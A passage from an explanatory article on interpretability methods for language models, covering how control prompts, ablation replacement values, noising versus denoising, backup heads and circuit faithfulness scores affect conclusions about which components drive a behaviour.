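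These heads may play a part in ordinary addition even though the model could still add perfectly after their outputs were replaced. The replacement outputs came from prompts on which the model was adding the same numbers, so if a head contributed to both the ordinary sum and the extra step, the replacement would have removed only its contribution to the extra step. Ye and colleagues suggest that earlier layers work out the ordinary sum, which may be right, but this comparison can't test it.

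There is better evidence that the extra step is a separate operation, because some of it doesn't depend on this pair of prompts. Ye and colleagues took the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones and added them to the model's residual stream on prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which contain no addition. Together, the outputs shifted the model towards "4", the next number up. No head did this alone. One promoted the next number up, another suppressed the original number, and a third promoted all larger digits.

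They found the same mechanism in other pairs of tasks, including one where the model answers a multiple-choice question and then shifts the letter of its answer. This resembles a conjunction test, because the extra step is similar across the pairs but the underlying task changes. The heads' shared role is therefore unlikely to be addition.

To save computing power, Ye and colleagues searched for the heads using prompts with only four examples. The model got 33% of these right, compared with 86% of prompts with sixteen examples. Because the model did not fully show the behaviour on many of the prompts used, the search could have missed heads with smaller effects.

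### "Greater than" with a trivial bound

In other experiments it is less obvious that the control repeats the computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The correct continuation is a number above 32. Their metric was the total probability of the valid endings minus the total probability of the invalid ones. GPT-2 averaged 81.7%.

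The control prompt changes the last two digits of the first year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". The sentence still describes a span of years, so the model may still look for a later year, although the comparison is now trivial because almost every year in the century is later than 1701.

Hanna and colleagues chose this control deliberately. A component that takes its input from the control will support years above 01, including wrong answers such as 1715, which produces a larger error than if the component did nothing. They also converted the outputs of individual MLP blocks into scores for each year. Two of the blocks raised the scores of years above the starting year for starting years from 02 to 98, so the computation probably continues at 01 too.

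They identified a circuit made up of four MLP blocks and a few attention heads. When they gave the control prompt to everything outside the circuit, the model still scored 72.7%. When they gave it to the circuit instead, the score fell to −36.6%.

If the model had stopped distinguishing later years from earlier ones and spread its probability evenly over the hundred possible endings, it would have scored about −2%. The score of −36.6% means that it put much more probability on years that were too early, as one would expect if it were still comparing years but with 1701 as the starting point. This is good evidence that the circuit carries the starting year and uses it to choose an answer, but weaker evidence that the circuit contains everything the model needs for the comparison.

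Some component might detect that the sentence calls for a later year. It would do the same on both prompts, so the search could not find it. The test that gave 72.7% would not reveal that it was missing from the circuit either, because the rest of the model still received a sentence about a span of years and could supply this information.

A sentence whose correct completion is an earlier year would be a better control for finding such a component. Hanna and colleagues tried "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", but GPT-2 still predicted later years, using the same circuit. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it always repeated the 32. These prompts can't serve as controls for the choice between "later" and "earlier", because the model doesn't make that choice correctly.

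A falling series such as "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16" is more promising. Given this series, GPT-2 spread its predictions about evenly on either side of 32 and relied on different heads and MLP blocks. However, a list of years has a different format from a sentence about a war, so the comparison would include that difference too.

### Thinking and not thinking about aquariums

A control prompt that forbids something usually has to name it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, tested whether a model can change its internal activity when prompted to. The researchers told the model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the control, they told it not to think about aquariums.

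In one experiment, models were told to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a particular word. The researchers measured how closely each model's activations matched a vector representing that word as it wrote the sentence. For reference, they also measured the match with vectors for other words the prompt did not mention. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most still represented it above the reference level when told not to think about it.

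Suppose the match is 0.10 with "think", 0.04 with "don't think" and 0.01 for unrelated words. The "think" match is 0.09 higher than the match for unrelated words, but only 0.06 higher than the "don't think" match. The remaining 0.03 is activity that occurs under both instructions, perhaps because both mention aquariums. Someone trying to find every component involved in representing aquariums would miss this part if they used the "don't think" control.

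The control suits the question the study addresses. Both prompts name aquariums, so the presence of the word can't explain the difference in activity between them. It remains unclear whether "think" raises the activity, "don't think" lowers it, or both.

Research on forbidden words suggests that telling a model not to use a word can make that word either more or less likely. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, both with and without an instruction not to use that word. The instruction usually made the word less likely, but it made the word more likely in 27% of the cases where the model went on to use it and in 13% of the cases where the model avoided it. These are output probabilities in a different model, so they don't settle what happened inside Claude.

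The introspection study included further controls to test whether positive or negative wording alone produced the gap. For example, the researchers wrote "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums" before asking for the sentence. In Claude Opus 4.1, the gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent. Together with the original prompts, these controls come close to a factorial design, with wording (positive or negative) as one factor and prompt type (instruction or passing remark) as the other. The two factors interact, since the wording matters mainly when it is part of an instruction.

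"If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" and its negative counterpart gave nearly the same results as direct instructions. When the prompt instead began "If I think about aquariums while you write the sentence", followed by a reward or a punishment for the model, the gap between the reward and punishment versions was again weak or absent. These wordings are especially well matched because both mention aquariums, thinking and a reward. The gap therefore seems to depend on who is supposed to do the thinking.

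### Controls that are too distant

The easiest way to avoid overmatching is to choose a control that has nothing in common with the target, but then the two differ in too many ways. If the target is a set of sums and the control is a set of news articles, they differ in format, length, topic and vocabulary as well as in whether the model has to add. A component that responds to any of the first four differences can look like part of the model's arithmetic ability.

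This matters most when researchers rank components and keep only those with the largest differences. The table gives the average activity of three invented components.

| Component responds to | Sums | News articles | Lists of numbers | Sums minus articles | Sums minus lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Short prompts | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Adding | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

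A researcher who compared sums with articles and kept the top two components would discard the only component that adds. Ablating those two might seem to support this choice, because a model that can't read digits can't do sums. The model would also struggle with dates and phone numbers, but a researcher who tested only sums would not notice this.

In brain imaging, the choice of control affects the maps of language regions that doctors use to plan surgery. The consensus recommendations on language mapping show how the map from one task, judging the meaning of words, changes when the control changes from rest to judging tones, even though the patient's language regions are the same in both cases.

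When a control is overmatched, a difference of zero is hard to interpret, because the component may contribute nothing in either run or be essential to both. A nonzero difference can still support a positive finding, as it did for the extra step when ordinary addition was the control. An undermatched control makes a large difference hard to interpret, because any of several factors could have caused it. The no-prompt baseline described in the previous section has this weakness, since deleting an instruction removes much more than its content.

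### The defence of relative claims

A closely matched control is arguably still not a mistake, because controls are meant to cancel shared processing, and the result is sound as long as the researcher states it as a comparison. The experiment supports the claim that the six heads account for the difference between ordinary and off-by-one addition, but not the broader claim that they perform off-by-one addition, which includes the adding. Heimersheim and Nanda take this view of patching in general. They write that a positive result means that the activations deal with the difference between the two prompts, and that it does not extend to behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

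Rana's study shows how cancellation can be useful. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, where it used the word, and in 93% of successes, where it avoided it. Comparing the two rules out this attention pattern as the reason some prompts fail and others don't.

Even here, comparing failures with successes can identify only what differs between them. Attention to the forbidden word might contribute to every failure, but the comparison would not reveal this if that attention were just as common in successes. In the same way, oxygen is necessary for house fires but doesn't explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not.

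I find the reply logically convincing, but it holds only if people keep the original wording. A phrase like "the greater-than circuit" is convenient, but it suggests a complete mechanism, when the experiment behind it varied only the starting year. Anyone who wants to remove an ability from a model also needs to know about the components that both prompts use.

### Checking whether a control is too close

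A graded series of controls can show where a component's contribution disappears. For "37 + 45 =", a researcher might use another sum, then "37 × 45 =", then a list of the same numbers, then prose. If the component behaves differently than it does on the target only once the control becomes a list, it probably responds to arithmetic in general. If it already behaves differently on the multiplication prompt, which has the same numbers, it may be specific to addition. Bakalova and colleagues used a series like this when they moved from correct country and capital pairs to mismatched pairs and random words. The series is easiest to interpret if each step changes one thing, and it requires the model to do what each prompt calls for.

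Researchers can also test directly whether the control run contains the quantity that the model is supposed to compute. If the control is the list "37 , 45 ,", they can train a probe to look for 82 in the activations. A successful probe would suggest that the model adds the numbers even when the prompt does not require a sum, but it would not prove this, because the probe might compute the sum itself from the two numbers.

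A component's output can also contain information that has little effect on the model's answer. Hanna and colleagues found that the outputs of certain heads were neatly ordered by starting year. But erasing the information about the year that a linear method could extract from those outputs lowered GPT-2's score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. A stronger test of the list would copy the suspected adder's output from the list run into a run on "26 + 31 =". If the model answered "82", the adder must have passed on something from the list that the model could use either as a sum or as the numbers to be added. The researcher could tell which by checking whether later components still do any adding.

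A factorial design helps when the task and the format may affect each other. It needs at least four sets of prompts, and the model has to behave as intended on all of them. This can seriously restrict the design's use with a small model, as GPT-2's failure with earlier years shows.

The most direct way to check for a component that both prompts use is to ablate it with a replacement value that does not come from the control. In the invented model, patching the recogniser from another sum replaces 1 with 1 and has no effect. Setting it to zero switches off the adder, and the model can no longer answer "82". If a component scores zero in the comparison but ablating it causes a large loss, the control may have cancelled it. The result still depends on the replacement value. Using the recogniser's average output over many sums would write 1 back in and hide the component again.

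## What to put in place of an ablated component

The value that replaces an ablated component's activation can alone determine whether the component appears to matter, as the recogniser in the invented addition model illustrates.

### Five replacement values

The table lists the usual choices, where *a(x)* is the component's activation on prompt *x*.

| Method | What replaces *a(x)* |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
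| Mean ablation | *μ*, the average of *a(x′)* over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample ablation | *a(x′)*, where *x′* is a random prompt from a set |
| Noise | *a(x)* + *ε*, where *ε* is random, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero |
| Optimal ablation | *c*, the constant that minimises the expected loss |

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024. They define the constant as

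*c* = the value of *a* that minimises E[*L*(*Mₐ(x)*, *M(x)*)]

Here *M(x)* is the intact model's output probabilities, *Mₐ(x)* is the output probabilities with the component fixed at *a*, and E is the average over prompts for the task. The loss *L* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. No formula gives *c* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and gradually adjust it by gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks.

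Zero, the mean, a resampled value and the optimal constant carry no information about the current prompt *x*. Adding noise can preserve some of that information, because *a(x)* is still part of the sum. Li and Janson tested how much this matters for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues had added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. This fell to 12.3% with noise, and to 8.7% when a learned constant replaced the subject's vectors.

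Li and Janson then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. The best group of layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability after the constant and 20.2% after noise. Background recovery, averaged over some middle layers, was 1.7% after the constant and 7.0% after noise. Li and Janson chose the constant to make recovery as large as possible, which partly explains its higher peak.

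### Constant and varying output

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, split an activation into two parts:

*a(x)* = *μ* + *δ(x)*

The mean *μ* is the component's average output over the reference set, and the deviation *δ(x)* is how far its output on this prompt differs from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation leaves *μ* in place and removes only *δ(x)*. If *g* is again the gradient of the metric, then for small changes

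effect of zero ablation ≈ (*μ* + *δ(x)*) · *g*

effect of mean ablation ≈ *δ(x)* · *g*

Suppose a head helps a model complete "The Colosseum is in". On every prompt about a landmark, it adds 10 to the logit of every city name and another 0.2 to the logit of the right city. The reference set has 20 prompts, each about a landmark in a different city. Each of these cities is the right answer once, so the head adds an average of 10.01 to its logit. The metric is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "the", another word that could come next.

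| Replacement | What the head adds to "Rome" | Metric | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 5.0 | |
| Zero | 0 | −5.2 | 10.2 |
| Mean | 10.01 | 4.81 | 0.19 |

After zero ablation the model predicts "the" instead of a city, which makes the head look essential. But the head looks almost irrelevant under mean ablation, because the model still predicts "Rome". Both results are correct, since the head makes the model predict a city but does little to determine which one.

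Mean ablation can also add a signal that the component did not produce on the target prompt. Suppose a head outputs 0 on the target prompt and on half of the reference prompts, but 10 on the other half. Zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation replaces the 0 with 5, so any harm comes from the added signal.

### The reference set as a hidden control

In mean ablation, the reference set acts as the control prompt. In the approximation for patching, the effect depended on the difference between *a(x)* and *a(x′)*. Mean ablation replaces *a(x′)* with an average over the many prompts in that set, so it leaves in place whatever those prompts share with the target. If they all come from the same task, mean ablation can miss a computation that the task always needs, as patching does with an overmatched control.

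For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues chose a reference set that avoids part of this problem. Ordinary IOI prompts repeat one of their two names, but the reference prompts use three different names, so they have no correct answer.

| Information | Mean over ordinary IOI prompts | Mean over three-name prompts | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next word should be a name | Survives | Survives | Removed |
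| One of the names occurs twice | Survives | Removed | Removed |
| Which names the sentence contains | Removed | Removed | Removed |

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a head that signals a repeated name might output 8 on every ordinary prompt and 0 on every prompt with three different names. Replacing its output on ordinary prompts with its mean over those prompts would leave the output at 8, so the head would appear to do nothing. If the mean came from the three-name prompts instead, the output would drop to 0 and the ablation would reveal the head's role.

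Ablating with either mean would not reveal a component that uses "gave a bottle of milk to" to predict that a person's name should follow, because a name should also come next in the reference prompts. If the prompts share a template, the means also preserve the positions of the three names. The resulting circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between names, but not everything the model needs to complete the sentence.

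The reference prompts should also align with the target by token position. Li and Janson calculated a separate mean for each position, but their IOI prompts varied in length, so fewer prompts contributed to the means at later positions. If only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and ablating the component at that position changes nothing for that prompt.

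### The argument against zero

Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing a component's activation with its mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

1. In training, later components received only the values that this component actually produced.
2. Zero may be far from all of those values. On landmark prompts, for example, the city head never adds less than 10 to a city name.
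3. Training gave later components no reason to respond sensibly to values they never received.
4. Some of the damage after zero ablation may therefore come from later components malfunctioning, rather than from the loss of what the ablated component contributed.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, avoids setting an ablated connection between two components to zero, because any resulting harm to the model may have come from losing a connection that mattered or from receiving an unfamiliar input.

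A developer could make zero an ordinary input for later components by training the model with dropout, which sets random components to zero. Later components would then learn to treat zero as a sign that a component carries no information. But Li and Janson point out that dropout produces a different model from the one under study. Dropout also tends to spread the same work over many components, which makes attribution harder.

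One weakness of the argument is that it applies to other replacements too. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron. Changing a single neuron to nearly any other value therefore creates a combination that the model never produces by itself. The mean may also be a value that the component never produces. If a head outputs 5 on half of the prompts and −5 on the other half, its mean is 0, and mean ablation is the same as zero ablation.

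Replacement values that the model normally produces can also mislead. When a researcher copies an activation from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in", later components may process the landmark as the Louvre. The answer "Paris" then reflects false information as well as the loss of true information.

A more basic objection is that a component's constant output may be part of the capability. In the invented example, the head's constant output supplies something the model needs to name a city after "The Colosseum is in". Mean ablation over landmark prompts leaves that output in place, so the measured effect of ablating the head doesn't include it.

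However, a constant output may have nothing to do with landmarks. The head may add a fixed amount on all text, and if later layers have adapted to it, removing it would disrupt the model on any task. Averaging the head's output over a wider reference set helps to tell these cases apart. If the head adds an average of 0.5 to city names on ordinary text, replacing its output with that average reduces its contribution to "Rome" from 10.2 to 0.5, and the metric falls by 9.7. Most of the constant output is then specific to prompts like this one. If the head adds about 10 to city names on all text, the replacement barely changes the metric, and zero ablation mostly measured the effect of removing a general offset.

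### Zeroing heads in reasoning models

Park and colleagues replaced ablated components with zero because they had no good reference set to average over. They studied models trained to write out long solutions to maths problems, and looked for "reasoning heads", which appeared in a model's circuit only after this training. Such solutions vary widely in length and content. At the same token position, one solution may contain the setup of an equation and another the check of an answer, so an average would blend the two.

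They tried mean ablation in a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions. They ablated five reasoning heads and, separately, five heads from the circuit the model had before that training. In both cases, accuracy on problems from the AMC, a US school maths competition, fell from about 60% to about 50%. Because mean ablation barely separated the two groups, they used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test. They take a large drop as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is to remove them completely.

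The table gives their results for this model, with about five to ten heads zeroed at a time. AIME is a harder maths competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The trivia heads came from a circuit for answering general knowledge questions.

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
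| Original model's heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| Trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zero ablation separates the groups of heads, but not always in the expected direction. Zeroing the reasoning heads hurt performance more on AIME, while zeroing the original model's heads hurt it more on GPQA and on AMC, the benchmark in the pilot. Some of the differences are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem.

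Zeroing the trivia heads gave a score of 0% on every test, which looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of reasoning. This could be the malfunction that the argument against zeroing predicts, or the heads could supply something that the model needs for all text. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing any of the three groups instead raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to at least 50.0%.

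A replacement's failure to separate two groups of heads is not in itself a reason to reject it, though Park and colleagues had an independent reason to distrust their means. The equal drops in the pilot may have come from a poor reference set, or they may have been accurate, if the varying output of both groups matters about equally on AMC problems. A researcher who keeps changing the replacement in search of a difference will probably find one.

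### How much damage the replacement causes

Li and Janson tried to measure how much of the damage from ablating a component comes from the replacement itself. They distinguish "deletion", the loss of information about the prompt, from "spoofing", the harm caused when the replacement supplies false information or conflicts with what other components supply.

For example, suppose a model must choose between "Rome" and "Paris" to complete a prompt about the Colosseum, and only one component carries the information about which landmark the prompt names. If that information disappeared, a sensible model would give each city a probability of 50%, and the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's output were instead replaced with its output on a prompt about the Louvre, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 100%. The loss would then be infinite, even though the model has lost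 no more information about the Colosseum than in the first case.

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as a constant can. No other replacement that ignores the prompt gives a lower expected loss. If three values give losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7, choosing among them at random gives an average of 1.0, while the best constant gives 0.4 or less. The mean would be the best constant if everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared error. Transformers are not linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

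In 2024, Li and Janson compared these methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, the table gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each of the other methods. It also gives each method's rank correlation with patching from a matched control, the same sentence with three different names. A correlation of 1 means that both methods rank the components in the same order.

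| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched control | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, the replacement caused about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 82% of that from resampling and 67% of that from the mean over IOI prompts. The choice between the two reference sets made little difference for the median component. It could still matter, because a median over 156 components would hardly change if only a few heads detected repeated names.

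These percentages depend on counting only information about the prompt as a real contribution. For the invented city head, the best constant would probably still add about 10 to every city name. Under Li and Janson's definition, nearly all the damage from zero ablation would then count as spoofing, even though the model can't name a city without that output. The results are good evidence that zero ablation measures much more than lost information, but they do not show that the rest is irrelevant to the capability.

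Optimal ablation can also understate a component's importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that the search for a constant might activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in the IOI circuit, which take over when the main name movers stop working. Every constant may also carry some false information. If a component always gives precise information about the prompt, it may have no value that means "unknown".

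### A circuit that fails with a different replacement

The choice of replacement matters more when a researcher ablates most of the model at once. Senthil Kumar trained small additions to eight models so that each could perform a task using fewer connections between its components. Every closed connection carried an activation from a control prompt with the same format but a different answer. One task was to complete a Python function's documentation by naming its third argument, with four possible answers.

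The final circuits for this task in Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had accuracies of 0.97 or higher when the closed connections carried control activations. Senthil Kumar also tested circuits for the task with mean ablation.

| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
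| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, so a score of 0.00 suggests that the mean values pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information. One possible reason is that averages over many prompts need not be consistent with one another, unlike activations from a single control prompt.

Training may also have contributed, because the models had adapted to control activations in the closed connections. But it can't be the whole explanation, because circuits in models without the extra training were similarly sensitive when Senthil Kumar closed a comparable share of their connections. Circuits that withstood a change of replacement generally kept most of the model, which fits with the Llama-3.2-1B circuit keeping the largest share of the three.

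The circuit is enough for the task when the rest of the model carries activations from a prompt with the same format. Those activations may supply information the task needs, such as the fact that the text is a Python function, so the claim is incomplete without this condition. For this reason, Senthil Kumar does not claim that the circuits would work with all other activity at zero. The same problem affects the faithfulness scores that researchers use to compare circuits.

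### Which replacement answers which question

The table matches each replacement with the question it suits best.

| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Can the model do the task with this component switched off completely? | Zero |
| Does the task need something from the component that it does not supply on ordinary text? | Mean over ordinary text |
| Does the answer depend on how the component's output varies within the task? | Mean over prompts for the task |
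| Does the answer depend on one factor, such as which name occurs twice? | Activation from a matched control, or mean over prompts without that factor |
| What happens if the component carries information from another prompt? | Resampled value |
| How well can the model do when the component carries no information about the prompt? | Optimal constant |

Noise is better suited to testing how much disturbance a model can tolerate than to measuring a component's contribution, because the amount of information that gets through depends on how much noise the researcher adds.

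Comparing two replacements can be more informative than using either alone. If replacing a component's output with zero has a large effect and replacing it with its mean over task prompts has almost none, the model depends on the component's constant output. Replacing it with the mean over ordinary text can then indicate whether that constant output is specific to the task. If the mean has a large effect and zero has almost none, the researcher should check whether the component is nearly inactive on the target prompt, since the mean may be adding a signal that the component doesn't produce there.

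## Necessity, sufficiency and the circuits a contrast finds

Noising patches a component's activation from the control run into the target run, and denoising patches it the other way. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising patch activations in opposite directions, so the components that the patch does not reach process the target prompt during noising and the control prompt during denoising. The results can therefore differ whenever one component's effect depends on another's.

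### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and only C directly affects the model's output. All three output 1 on the target prompt and 0 on the control. C could be an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when A and B both do, or an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one of them does.

| Patched component | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
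| A | Breaks | No effect | No effect | Restores |
| B | Breaks | No effect | No effect | Restores |
| C | Breaks | Restores | Breaks | Restores |

With the AND gate, noising A leaves C with inputs of 0 and 1, which switches it off. Denoising A gives C inputs of 1 and 0, so C stays off. Noising therefore finds all three components and denoising finds only C. With the OR gate, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C, because C is on whenever either input is 1.

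The arithmetic is the same as in a factorial design. If *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, the metric is

*m* = *b* + *p·A* + *q·B* + *I·A·B*

Noising A changes the metric from *b* + *p* + *q* + *I* to *b* + *q*, an effect of *p* + *I*. Denoising A changes it from *b* to *b* + *p*, an effect of *p*. The two effects differ by *I*, the interaction. For the AND gate, *p* and *q* are 0 and *I* is 1. For the OR gate, *p* and *q* are 1 and *I* is −1. If A and B simply add to the metric, *I* is 0 and noising and denoising have the same effect. A larger effect from noising than from denoising therefore suggests that the components depend on each other, and a smaller one suggests that they can substitute for each other.

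The choice of control still matters. Suppose the control prompt switches off A but leaves B on. With the AND gate, denoising A now restores the behaviour, but patching B has no effect in either direction because B is the same on both prompts. With the OR gate, C stays on in the control run, so there is no difference to study. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb that a narrow set of prompts makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

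### "Nobel Peace" in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up "Nobel Peace" circuit contains an AND gate, because its neuron activates only when it receives both "Peace" and the copy of "Nobel" that the head supplies. With random words as the control, noising shows that the neuron, the head and the vectors for both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient, because restoring the head's output supplies "Nobel" but leaves the neuron with the wrong second word.

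However, the neuron does not produce the behaviour alone. Its activation in the target run already reflects the head's output, so copying that activation also copies the head's effect on the neuron.

Path patching can separate these contributions. Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives, whereas path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another. Denoising can succeed with a slice across the circuit, but noising requires the full circuit. To restore "Prize", a researcher needs to denoise only two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because this also restores the head's input to the neuron. To maintain "Prize" while noising everything else, the researcher has to leave all three paths untouched, including the one from the head to the neuron.

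### When another component takes over

Redundancy makes parts of a model behave like an OR gate. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads take over when name movers are ablated. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that it made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference and its backup normally adds nothing. When the main head stops working, the backup adds 2.1.

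| Heads ablated | Main head adds | Backup adds | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | |
| Main head | 0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ablating one head at a time makes the main head look less than a third as important as it is and doesn't reveal the backup at all. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% of the effect is usually still large enough to notice. That helps with a model's most important heads, but a moderately important head's reduced effect may fall below a threshold. Researchers can't correct for this by dividing every effect by 0.3, because the amount of self-repair varies between inputs (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

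Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the problem comes from the theory of causation behind these tests. According to David Lewis, an event causally depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause but not without it. This definition works badly when an event has several sufficient causes, which philosophers call overdetermination. If two people each drop a lit match on the same haystack, the fire depends on neither match, since either would have been enough. Ablating one component at a time applies the same definition, so it can miss both components when each is sufficient for a behaviour.

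Mueller's other argument is that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been safe without it. Self-repair has the same structure. The ablation activates a backup head, and the right answer then depends on that head, but the model would also have answered correctly without the ablation.

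A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can therefore leave out the steps that explain how an important component works. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small open model. Previous researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which included a feature (a direction in activation space) that promotes the next item in a sequence. The circuit did not show where this feature got its information. Mueller repeated the search, measuring the feature's own activation instead of the logit difference, and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. However, a circuit that included every such local dependency would soon be too large to understand.

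### Ways to detect redundancy

Joint ablation is the most direct answer. In the table, ablating both heads has an effect of 3, although their separate effects add up to only 0.9. But it is hard to know which heads to combine, because the 144 heads in GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Neuroscientists have used the same strategy. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that keeps a planned movement active during a delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. The results suggest that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

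Path patching offers another solution. If a researcher changes only what the main head sends directly to the output, the backup receives its usual input and doesn't respond. In the invented example, this measures the main head's full effect of 3, but it still doesn't identify the backup.

Denoising would find both components of an OR gate as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, where both are active on the target prompt and either can produce the answer. Backup heads are harder to find because they may contribute little until another component fails. In the example, copying the backup's activation from the target run would copy a contribution of 0, so finding a dormant backup requires disrupting the main head first.

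### Relevance and role

An effect on the output shows that a component matters causally, but not what operation it performs. Hu and colleagues call the first its causal relevance and the second its causal role. They give the example of the zebra finch, whose song is disrupted at once when a certain brain region is suddenly silenced but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. They explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive input from the region, so the immediate effect doesn't measure what the region itself contributes.

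The comparison with language models is imperfect, because the finch recovers over time while a transformer compensates within a single run, with unchanged weights. But in both cases the measured effect of disabling a part combines the loss of that part with the response of the others. That response can make the part look more important, as in the silenced finch, or less important, as with backup heads.

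Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating what it supposedly does and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. For example, if a head signals that a name has occurred twice, removing the repetition should change the head's output, and the name movers should then attend differently. Replacing both names with new ones in the same pattern should change the head's output much less. A fall in the logit difference after ablation would not distinguish this head from one that copies the name.

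### Scoring a whole circuit

When researchers test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it, they usually report its faithfulness:

*F* = (*m(C)* − *m(∅)*) / (*m(M)* − *m(∅)*)

Here *m(M)* is the metric for the full model, *m(C)* the metric when only the circuit processes the target prompt normally, and *m(∅)* the metric when the researcher replaces everything. As with the recovery score for a single patch, 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the fully replaced model. Scores can exceed 1, for example if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

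Rearranging the formula shows why the fully replaced model matters:

*F* = 1 − (*m(M)* − *m(C)*) / (*m(M)* − *m(∅)*)

The numerator is how far the circuit's logit difference falls short of the full model's. If the full model has a logit difference of 5 and the circuit has 4, the numerator is 1.

| What the replacement leaves | Fully replaced model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for the wrong answer | −5 | 0.9 |
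| No preference | 0 | 0.8 |
| Part of the behaviour | 3 | 0.5 |

The circuit falls short by 1 in every row, which is a tenth of the gap in the first row and half of it in the last. A control with the opposite answer can therefore make a circuit look better just by widening the gap. In a real experiment *m(C)* would change as well, because the circuit would receive different activations from the rest of the model.

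Faithfulness also doesn't establish that the circuit is complete or unique. If A and B form an OR gate, a circuit that contains only A can have a faithfulness score of 1. A researcher can detect the omission by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, since B will then produce the behaviour by itself.

### How automated discovery uses the control

Searching for circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, which treats the model as a graph and removes connections from it. The nodes are the model's components, and each connection carries one component's output to another.

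1. Start with the full model running on the target prompt.
2. Choose one connection and replace what it carries with the corresponding activation from the control prompt.
3. Measure how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
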